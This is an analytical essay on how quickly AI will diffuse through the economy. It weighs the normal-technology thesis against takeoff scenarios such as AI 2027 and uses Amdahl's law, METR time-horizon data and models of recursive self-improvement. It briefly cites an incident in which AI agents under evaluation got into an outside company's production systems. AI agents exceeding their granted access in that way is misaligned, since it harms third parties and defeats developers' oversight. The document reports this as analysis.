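Output grows by 4.8% in the first year but only 1.2% in the twenty-first, when 13% of workers remain in the fast sector. Output can never more than double, however good AI becomes. Real consumers are more flexible than assumed here, but the main assumption is that AI never improves the slow sector. If AI could do the work of both sectors, output would have no such limit. Cowen thinks that much of government and other subsidised work will resist AI for a long time.

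His second reason is that people become the bottleneck as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will depend on how fast regulators approve them. He also cites the O-ring model, in which the worst performer in a process determines the productivity of the whole. Where people and AI work together, he expects the worst performers soon to be the people, so much of a better model's intelligence would be wasted. But this gives firms a reason to take people out of the process, so the limit lasts only where the law or customers require people, or where AI is too unreliable to replace them.

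Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point, which he says would make the world very different after a few decades. That increase alone would make output only about 16% higher after thirty years than without AI. He also mentions that electricity took forty years to spread, but he expects AI to spread faster.

### The replies

Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. He and his colleagues expect AI to start improving itself in this way within two to ten years of their reply.

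Alexander and his colleagues argue that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis predictor, but its doctors can consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The guide, which came later, cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys measured different uses, so both could be right. They show that doctors can start using AI without their hospital's approval, though occasional consultations would not change how a hospital is organised.

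Alexander and his colleagues also object to measuring AI's importance by hours of use. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon's website, yet it changed retailing. So the low share of working hours in which Americans use AI may understate its importance. But the Amazon example also supports the case for a slow rollout, because the company had to build warehouses and delivery networks to go with its website.

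Their most important point is that their scenario depends on adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces, not by ordinary firms. The laboratories are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can try a new model as soon as they have built it. Cowen's university committees could not slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that this is a large omission.

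Alexander and his colleagues also argue that learning from the real world need not take decades. Teenagers can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so the slow progress of driverless cars may only mean that current AI learns inefficiently. This weakens the argument about training, but the maker of a car that learned quickly would still have to prove that it was safe.

The 2026 critique *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But its author objects to their choice of comparison, because social media, search engines and smartphones spread in years rather than decades, and no earlier technology could stand in for human thought. She also points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code, which undercuts the claim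 that products will go on needing large amounts of hand-written software. That claim looks weaker now than when it was made, but the gains in finished software have so far been much smaller than the gains in code.

Another commentary, *Lab vs. Life*, concludes that the thesis depends on a prediction that no fast path exists to AI general and capable enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and on people choosing to keep supervising AI even when they are tempted to let it run alone. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as partly a recommendation. Their timetable therefore depends on firms and governments resisting that temptation, and we cannot predict from the history of electricity whether they will.

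### What both sides accept

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out where the two sides agree. Both think AI will be a normal technology until there is strong AGI, which they define as AI systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. Until then, both expect industries to hand over tasks gradually, because when AI automates one part of a process, another part will slow it down. They also agree that if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal at all.

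The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. They doubt that a laboratory could build strong AGI by itself, because they think an AI system would have to learn through use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could learn.

Some of the participants had met at a workshop that July to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be much surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website in late 2029. High test scores or failures at everyday tasks would therefore do little to settle the argument before the end of the decade.

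Both sides thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks doubtful. *AI is not normal technology* cites OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Whether this counts as independent scientific discovery depends on how much people helped and whether mathematics is a science, but it is closer than either side seems to have expected so soon.

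### Testing the thesis against 2026

Some critics suspect that the thesis would fit any outcome. Alexander and his colleagues could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a date for transformative AI. The guide also tells readers not to change their minds about the thesis because of a single disappointing model or breakthrough. *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is not usefully more intelligent than people working with AI. Any improvement in the AI also improves the team, so the claim is nearly true by definition.

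The complaint is right about that claim but not about the whole thesis. According to the joint statement, the normal-technology view will have failed if strong AGI is in use within a decade. But the thesis lacks an early test. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted its account of jobs because American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. But *AI 2027* also predicts a fairly normal economy until shortly before strong AGI, so these figures do little to show which view is right.

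Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about risk are easier to check. They wrote that AI's risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how, in July 2026, AI agents being evaluated by their developer got into an outside company's production systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI system able to act on the live internet is already deployed, whatever its developer calls the exercise. But if deployment can happen during a test, before there are any customers, then slow adoption gives society no time to prepare for that kind of harm. In May, they had accepted a similar point about human attackers in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for slow economic effects does not depend on this, because breaking into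 a company is much easier than reorganising one.

They also think that chance limits how well anyone can do in many areas, and that people are already close to that limit. They therefore predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

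*AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the other person, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests of this kind, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Even when researchers had asked people to give up a £20 bonus, the money went to charity, which people often support voluntarily. The debate result therefore doesn't refute their prediction as written. It is also weak evidence of how close people are to the limit of persuasion, unless the human debaters were highly trained.

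The critique also cites cases that fit the wording more closely, including suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These cases are serious, but individual cases cannot show what the chatbot caused, or whether a trained person would have been less persuasive.

The same critique cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI forecast better than the median member of the public but was about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. AI would match superforecasters in mid-2027 if the institute's trend line held. The prediction is that AI will not forecast meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with their own tools, so a clear lead over such teams would contradict it but parity would not.

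The guide also says that progress in AI can improve the human side, which makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the best AI available, the AI alone can win only when the people make its forecasts worse. This eventually happened in chess, where, according to the critique, people stopped adding anything to the best programs around 2013. A fairer test would give both sides the same AI and the same questions for several seasons and measure whether the people still improved the forecasts.

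## The argument that AI can adopt itself

Narayanan, Hanson and Cowen all treat AI as something that people have to fit into their work, as factory owners had to do with electric motors. If AI systems become able to work as people do, they could carry out much of their own adoption. Unlike a motor, they could redesign a factory and train its operators, as a good engineer can. Several of the historical causes of delay would then disappear.

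### The comparison with skilled immigrants

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) with immigrants. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes him asking how highly skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants "manage to integrate into the economy immediately". These immigrants work out for themselves where they can be useful and learn whatever they lack, without anyone redesigning the country's firms before they arrive. Byrnes argues that AGI will be able to do this too.

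Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, defines AGI as chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company or learning a new skill. This would be far more capable than a chatbot, and he stresses that it does not exist yet. He thinks economists overlook the possibility because they divide the economy into labour and capital, and count anything that isn't human as capital. Firms could buy and copy AGI like equipment, but it would also look for work like a person. His comparison concerns how fast AGI would spread once built, so it gives no date for when that will happen.

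Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks AGI would be even easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It could read all of the company's messages and files in minutes and use what other copies had learned. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas a firm could start another copy of an AI system that had already done well.

Patel argues that because companies hire people all the time, they would also hire AI if it were as capable as a person. Since they mostly don't, he concludes that today's models lack the necessary abilities. He calls the explanation that new technology takes time to spread "cope".

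He cites the AI laboratories' revenue as evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he wrote that the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. He exaggerated, because a ten-thousandth of $30 trillion is $3 billion, and Anthropic alone took in $4.59 billion that year. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $110 billion a year, but $30 trillion is still nearly 300 times as much.

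But revenue is a poor measure of what AI can do, because competition could make AI labour very cheap. If AI did $30 trillion worth of work for a hundredth of the wages, the laboratories would collect $300 billion, less than three times what the two companies earn now. The number of jobs that AI does from start to finish would be a better measure.

### Why Patel is cautious now and bullish later

Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so building a training programme for each would cost more than it saved, whereas a human employee learns them from a few comments.

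He also points out that the laboratories pay other companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. This would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such things by themselves on the job.

Patel expects some progress on the problem soon but thinks that matching human learning may take another five to ten years. He expects AI to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, though revenue may reach that level well before then. His argument therefore supports slow change now but very fast change after AGI, which he expects within a decade or two. He then expects billions of human-like minds that can copy themselves and pool what they learn, which makes him "explosively bullish in the long term".

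Even then, he doesn't expect one company to jump ahead. He thinks its rivals would soon copy the first partial solution, and that the millionth AI consultant would learn little on the job that the others hadn't already learned.

### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a middle position in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Patel. He agreed that AGI did not exist yet but insisted that diffusion caused a real delay. In his view, model capabilities are growing exponentially, and the models' spread through the economy follows on a second exponential, faster than that of any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast".

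Amodei's example is Claude Code. A developer can set it up easily, so in principle a large company could start using it as quickly as a start-up. But the large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to justify the cost and explain to managers further down how perhaps 3,000 developers will get it. Start-ups therefore adopt new products many months earlier. Even so, Amodei said that large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and that some were shortening their purchasing procedures.

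He also cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year to an annual rate of around $10 billion at the start of 2026. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. Annualized third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion, so revenue had kept pace with tenfold yearly growth until then, although it grew much less in the third quarter than in the second.

Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and he had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three. He expected trillions of dollars in revenue a year or two later, but said it could take five. Counting from February 2026, the trillions would arrive between about 2028 and 2031, or as late as 2034 with the five-year delay. He sells AI, so he has an interest in short estimates. But he also gave examples of slower change, such as polio, which survives in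 some places decades after scientists developed a vaccine.

Amodei and Patel disagree most about learning on the job. Amodei thinks AI could earn trillions without it. A model can already read about a million words or parts of words at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and it adapts to what it has read. He said developers rarely complain that Claude Code is new to their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because most of what a programmer needs to know is in the code. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and nobody has written that down. If Patel is right, AI's success in programming is a poor guide to how it will do in other jobs. Amodei expects a capable enough system to study old episodes, read comments and ask questions.

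### How far the comparison with hiring holds

Hiring is slow, though much faster than rebuilding a factory. A firm needs a vacancy and a budget, and a new employee may take months to become useful. This objection only makes it more plausible that adopting AI would take months than days.

A more serious problem is that firms and laws are already set up for human employees, with standard contracts, insurance policies and rules about who is responsible for a mistake. Even so, a foreign doctor usually has to qualify again before treating patients, however competent she is. An AI doctor would need a licence too, and legislators might first have to decide whether a machine can hold one.

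Copies also create a risk of many identical mistakes at once. If one accountant misunderstands a tax rule, only that accountant's clients are affected, whereas a thousand copies of an AI system may all misapply the rule on the same day. A firm would therefore have reason to test an AI system longer than a job applicant, and to limit what it can do without approval. The AI agents that got into another company's systems in July 2026 are another reason to be careful with permissions.

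Unwritten knowledge is weaker support for the slow-rollout view. New employees lack it too, but they learn it by watching and asking questions. An AI system that could do the same would overcome this obstacle, so the problem is a lack of capability, as Patel argues.

The comparison also works better for one immigrant than for a hundred million. A newcomer joins a firm that already has equipment, customers and managers. If the workforce suddenly doubled, most of the new workers, however skilled, would have to wait for firms to add more of these. AI workers could do some of that work, but they would need robots to pour concrete or lay cables.

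Cowen doubts that intelligence is worth as much as this argument assumes. He notes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests that adding intelligence to a workplace does not raise output dramatically. Patel, by contrast, points to the enormous sums Meta has been willing to pay top AI researchers. Both can be right, because a small difference in ability may matter a great deal in a few jobs but little in most. Neither comparison shows what would happen if intelligence became cheap everywhere.

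### How the remaining human work limits the gain

Suppose a job takes a person one hour per unit of output, and AI then makes a share s of the work instant. The person still spends 1 − s hours on the rest, so the most they can produce in an hour is

1/(1 − s)

If AI only speeds up that share by a factor of *a*, the overall speedup is 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*a*), which approaches the first formula as *a* grows. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Amodei cited it to explain why progress at Anthropic depends on removing whatever still slows the work.

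| Share of the work that becomes instant | Maximum output per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the potential gain comes from automating the last part of each job. An AI system that does half of every job, however quickly, can at most double output, while raising its share from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum from ten times the original output to twenty.

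In the February interview, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. By the same formula, that is the gain we would expect if AI had made 13% to 17% of the work instant. Yet he also said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, so most of the time must have gone into work other than writing code, including directing and checking the AI.

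The formula can overstate the gain because it assumes that people can move to the remaining work. A chemist can't use the time she saves to approve her own drug. If a drug takes ten years to develop, including six for trials and approval, making everything else instant still leaves a six-year wait.

It also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, so a new firm can exceed the limit by eliminating some of them. Suppose an established insurer automates 90% of its claims work and raises output tenfold. Suppose also that passing files between departments and reconciling old databases make up six percentage points of the remaining 10%. A new insurer that lets one AI system handle each claim from beginning to end doesn't need to do either. That leaves only 4% of the original work for people, and output per hour can rise 25-fold. But people still have to do that 4%, which might include inspecting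 damaged houses or making decisions that the law reserves for a person.

This fits the evidence from cotton mills and cloud computing, where new firms had less to undo. But a new insurer needs a licence, capital and customers who trust it. Even if it uses AI perfectly from the first day, the economy changes only as fast as such firms grow or established ones copy them.

A true drop-in worker would raise s to 100%, and people would no longer set the limit, so it matters how close AI systems are to doing whole jobs.

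### How close are drop-in workers?

METR measures an AI system's task horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
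| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Few employers would keep somebody who failed at half of their assignments, so the 80% horizon is the better guide to what a firm can delegate. Many jobs require more than that. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

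Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, h is 720 minutes and p is 0.8 when t is 70. This makes (70/720)^b equal to 1/4, so b is about 0.6. Setting p to 0.9 gives a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows how a system with a twelve-hour 50% horizon can still be unreliable at short tasks. This unreliability matters less when mistakes are easy to find and the AI can try again.

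The longest horizons are the least certain. After METR (2026) expanded its test in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, at 16 hours or more, but warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR does not measure every model, and as of October, the page's last logged update was from 8 May. The table therefore provides little information about the best models available by the end of 2026.

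*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a larger share of spending on computing and can no longer expand so quickly. Starting from Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would reach 170 hours (one working month) in spring 2028 at the faster rate and in summer 2030 at the slower one. But between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold while the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold. The confidence intervals are too wide to show whether this difference is real.

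Even a one-month horizon would not make an AI system an employee. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and they have clear instructions and results that can be scored. Employees often have to find out what their manager wants and adjust when that changes.

Most office jobs also require using many ordinary programs. OSWorld tests this skill by giving an AI system tasks to complete by operating a computer. Amodei recalled that scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, and he named unreliable computer use as one of the things blocking deployment. If an afternoon's work contained ten separate tasks, a system that succeeded at each 70% of the time would complete all ten on about 3% of afternoons. Scores may have improved since February, but a drop-in worker would have to fail rarely, or at least notice when it had failed.

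### Chips and electric power

A drop-in worker could skip the training course but would still need chips and electricity. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by a Yale economist in which computing power, rather than skill, becomes the scarce resource after AGI. Firms would first use it for "bottleneck" work that the economy needs in order to grow, such as producing energy. People would keep many of the less important jobs because computing power would be worth more elsewhere.

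Limited supply was a major cause of delay in electrification, and AWS's shortage of capacity shows that supply is already limiting AI. Amodei said that a data centre takes a year or two to build, so an AI company has to decide how much computing to buy long before it knows how many customers it will have.

To illustrate the risk, he said that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach an annual rate of $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if the company committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was spending more cautiously than its rivals for this reason. Doubts about how fast customers will adopt AI can therefore delay construction of the data centres that faster adoption would need.

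How long chips and power would delay a rollout depends on how much power each AI worker uses. If each used a kilowatt, including cooling, the 3.9 gigawatts that AWS added in 2025 would support 3.9 million of them, and supporting a hundred million would take about 26 years of building at that rate. If better software cut the power to 100 watts each, it would take less than three years. The human brain uses about 20 watts, so such efficiency is physically possible, although nobody knows when engineers will achieve it. Several companies are also building at once, and they can start from the existing power grid and data centres. Chips and power are therefore more likely to delay a rollout by years than by the four decades that factories took to electrify.

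### Slow diffusion or missing capability?

Low use of AI across the economy fits both explanations, so the best evidence comes from places where the usual obstacles to adoption are absent. Patel's business is a small example. He has tried for years to build AI tools for simple text tasks, and he has no compliance department to stop him. He says AI does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't coach it to improve as he would an employee, and he still hires people.

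Researchers could apply the same test to thousands of new firms whose founders want to use AI for everything. If AI is capable and only old habits limit its use, many of these firms should grow large with very few employees. If they instead hire people for ordinary office jobs as soon as they can afford to, even though they can buy as much computing as they want, AI's limited capability is the more likely obstacle. The test would have to exclude jobs that the law reserves for people.

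A direct experiment would give an AI system and a new employee the same job for six months, with the same manager, files and permissions. If the AI did as well throughout and similar firms still refused to use it, slow diffusion would be the explanation. If it was ahead in the first week but behind by the sixth month, the AI would be missing the ability to learn on the job.

The evidence so far favours missing capability over slow adoption as the main reason AI has not taken over most whole jobs. In programming, slow adoption explains part of the delay, since large firms take months longer than start-ups to approve tools that already work. But the company that He and colleagues studied put no limit on its engineers' use of AI, and people there still reviewed most of the proposed changes.

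## AI that speeds up AI research

Most of the delays in the spread of electricity and cloud computing arose between the technology's makers and its buyers. An AI laboratory can avoid them by using a new model in its own research before releasing it to customers. If the model helps the laboratory build a better one sooner, and the better one helps even more, AI could improve very quickly while ordinary firms use it no more than they do now. Many people who expect a takeoff within a few years base that forecast on this feedback loop.

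Electric motors offer no precedent for AI that speeds up AI research, because a motor could not design a better motor. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. Light bulbs and dynamos raised productivity as they spread through the economy. The microscope made research more productive, and it could do so when only a few scientists used it, before any factory had reorganized. The forty years that electrification took are therefore a poor guide to how soon a research tool starts to have an effect.

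Baily and colleagues find that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a research tool, like the microscope. They still expect its benefits to depend on how quickly the economy absorbs it, and economies have usually absorbed new technologies slowly. The feedback loop also requires AI to build better AI, whereas microscopes helped biologists make discoveries but did not build better microscopes.

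### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes the loop month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains AI systems to be good at AI research and uses them internally first. Early in 2026, these systems speed up the company's algorithmic progress (ways of getting more from the same computing power) by 50%. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI that programs as well as the best people, and algorithmic progress is four times as fast as it would be without AI. By September, a system better than any human researcher has raised this to about fifty times, and only a shortage of computing power for experiments keeps it from going higher. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

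In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 49, and superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2029. But most of the scenario's speed comes from AI accelerating AI research in 2027, so grading the 2025 predictions mainly tests the scenario's starting point.

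The later stages are so fast because AI systems can be copied. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes a paper in which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. They accept that scarce hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of automating the last tasks could prevent an intelligence explosion.

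### When does a loop speed up?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In its simplest form it is

dA/dt = A^(1−b) · R^a

Here A is the efficiency of a laboratory's algorithms and R is its research effort. The exponent a measures how strongly progress responds to effort, so if a is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy improvements. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of R^a/A^b, so if effort stays constant and b is positive, growth slows down. Economists have found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, which need more and more research to keep improving at the same rate.

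When AI does the research, effort grows with A. If R is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b), and each doubling of A takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases with a = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| Doubling of A | Months it takes if b = 0.5 | Months it takes if b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 13.8 |
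| Third | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 20.9 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 24.0 |

With b = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. Nothing real can grow without limit, so the model must break down before then, but the first five doublings would take only 34 months. With b = 1.2, the first five take almost seven years, and each doubling takes longer than the last. AI does all of the research in both cases, so full automation alone does not guarantee an explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good assumed in 1965 that it would.

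The two cases look the same for the first year, so early data is hard to interpret. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate and can also be rapid without being self-amplifying.

### Computing power and experiments

The assumption that R grows in proportion to A is generous, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting.

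Suppose effort is R = A^s · E^(1−s), where E is the computing available for experiments and s is the weight of AI labour. If E is fixed, each doubling takes 2^(b−as) times as long as the last. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and s = 0.4, each takes 1.07 times as long. Progress now gradually slows in what was the explosive case, even though ideas are no harder to find than before.

Under this formula, extra AI labour can still partly make up for missing chips. If it cannot, s shrinks as AI labour becomes plentiful, and progress comes to depend on the supply of chips. That supply has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so research would slow but not stop. The economists Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

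Some improvements also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but 1.5 times at small scale. Other improvements are limited in size. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. AI might therefore bring rapid progress wherever results are easy to check, but only until it had used up those opportunities.

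*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already achieved a 33-fold speedup. The Decoder reports that six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, made only small further contributions. METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 of work for each additional 1%, so $10,000 of their work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

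Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research has many easy gains left, which he sees as a reason to expect faster progress. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes his comparison with mathematics, where AI went within a few years from failing at four-digit sums to results he considers historic. Patel thinks AI research also rewards persistence. He and the apple-picking model can both be right about what the agents do. They differ on how many gains are within the agents' reach, and the NanoGPT result is weak evidence on that because people had already found so many of the easy improvements there.

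### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, the product of three numbers must exceed 1.

The first number is the return to research, which equals a/b in the model above. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5. The third, the effect of better AI on research effort, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

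When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no proven benefit for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop of AI speeding up AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

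The 9% is probably too high, since it is based on employees' own estimates. Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat below fourfold, according to The Decoder. Kwa calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code would make them 2.8 times as productive, as long as its quality had not fallen. That would be about 7% per point. But the 15% threshold is uncertain too, since it is based on growth rates from before coding agents became common. METR (2026), where two of the paper's economists work, calls the calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

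The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the formula used by Cunningham and colleagues, a gap that large would mean AI had made researchers only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that each further gain takes more computing and money. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view from the rising cost of each unit of progress. In September 2026, Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. That conclusion was reasonable given the public data, but evidence from inside Anthropic has since weakened it.

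### What the laboratories reported

Anthropic's research automation index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to InfoCom, people oversaw only the general direction of the work Claude led. Anthropic made the ratings using its own models, which it also sells.

By Amdahl's law, making 26% of the work instant would by itself multiply output per researcher by at most 1.35. Anthropic had set stricter precautions for when AI let it make two years of progress in one. The company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

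OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily AI use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August, but it doesn't measure how much the researchers discovered.

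### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence came on 5 November 2026, when METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated the acceleration at about 2 times, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

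METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that the August risk report had understated the acceleration.

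Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to appear fast, although it was also asking the industry to slow down. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to their models.

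The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that the index might exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look better by comparison. Earlier accelerations also had other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

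Staff estimates were much higher than METR's. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, and had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey (METR, 2026). If the staff figure were even roughly right, a doubling of the company's pace would suggest that something other than labour, probably computing power for experiments, was limiting progress.

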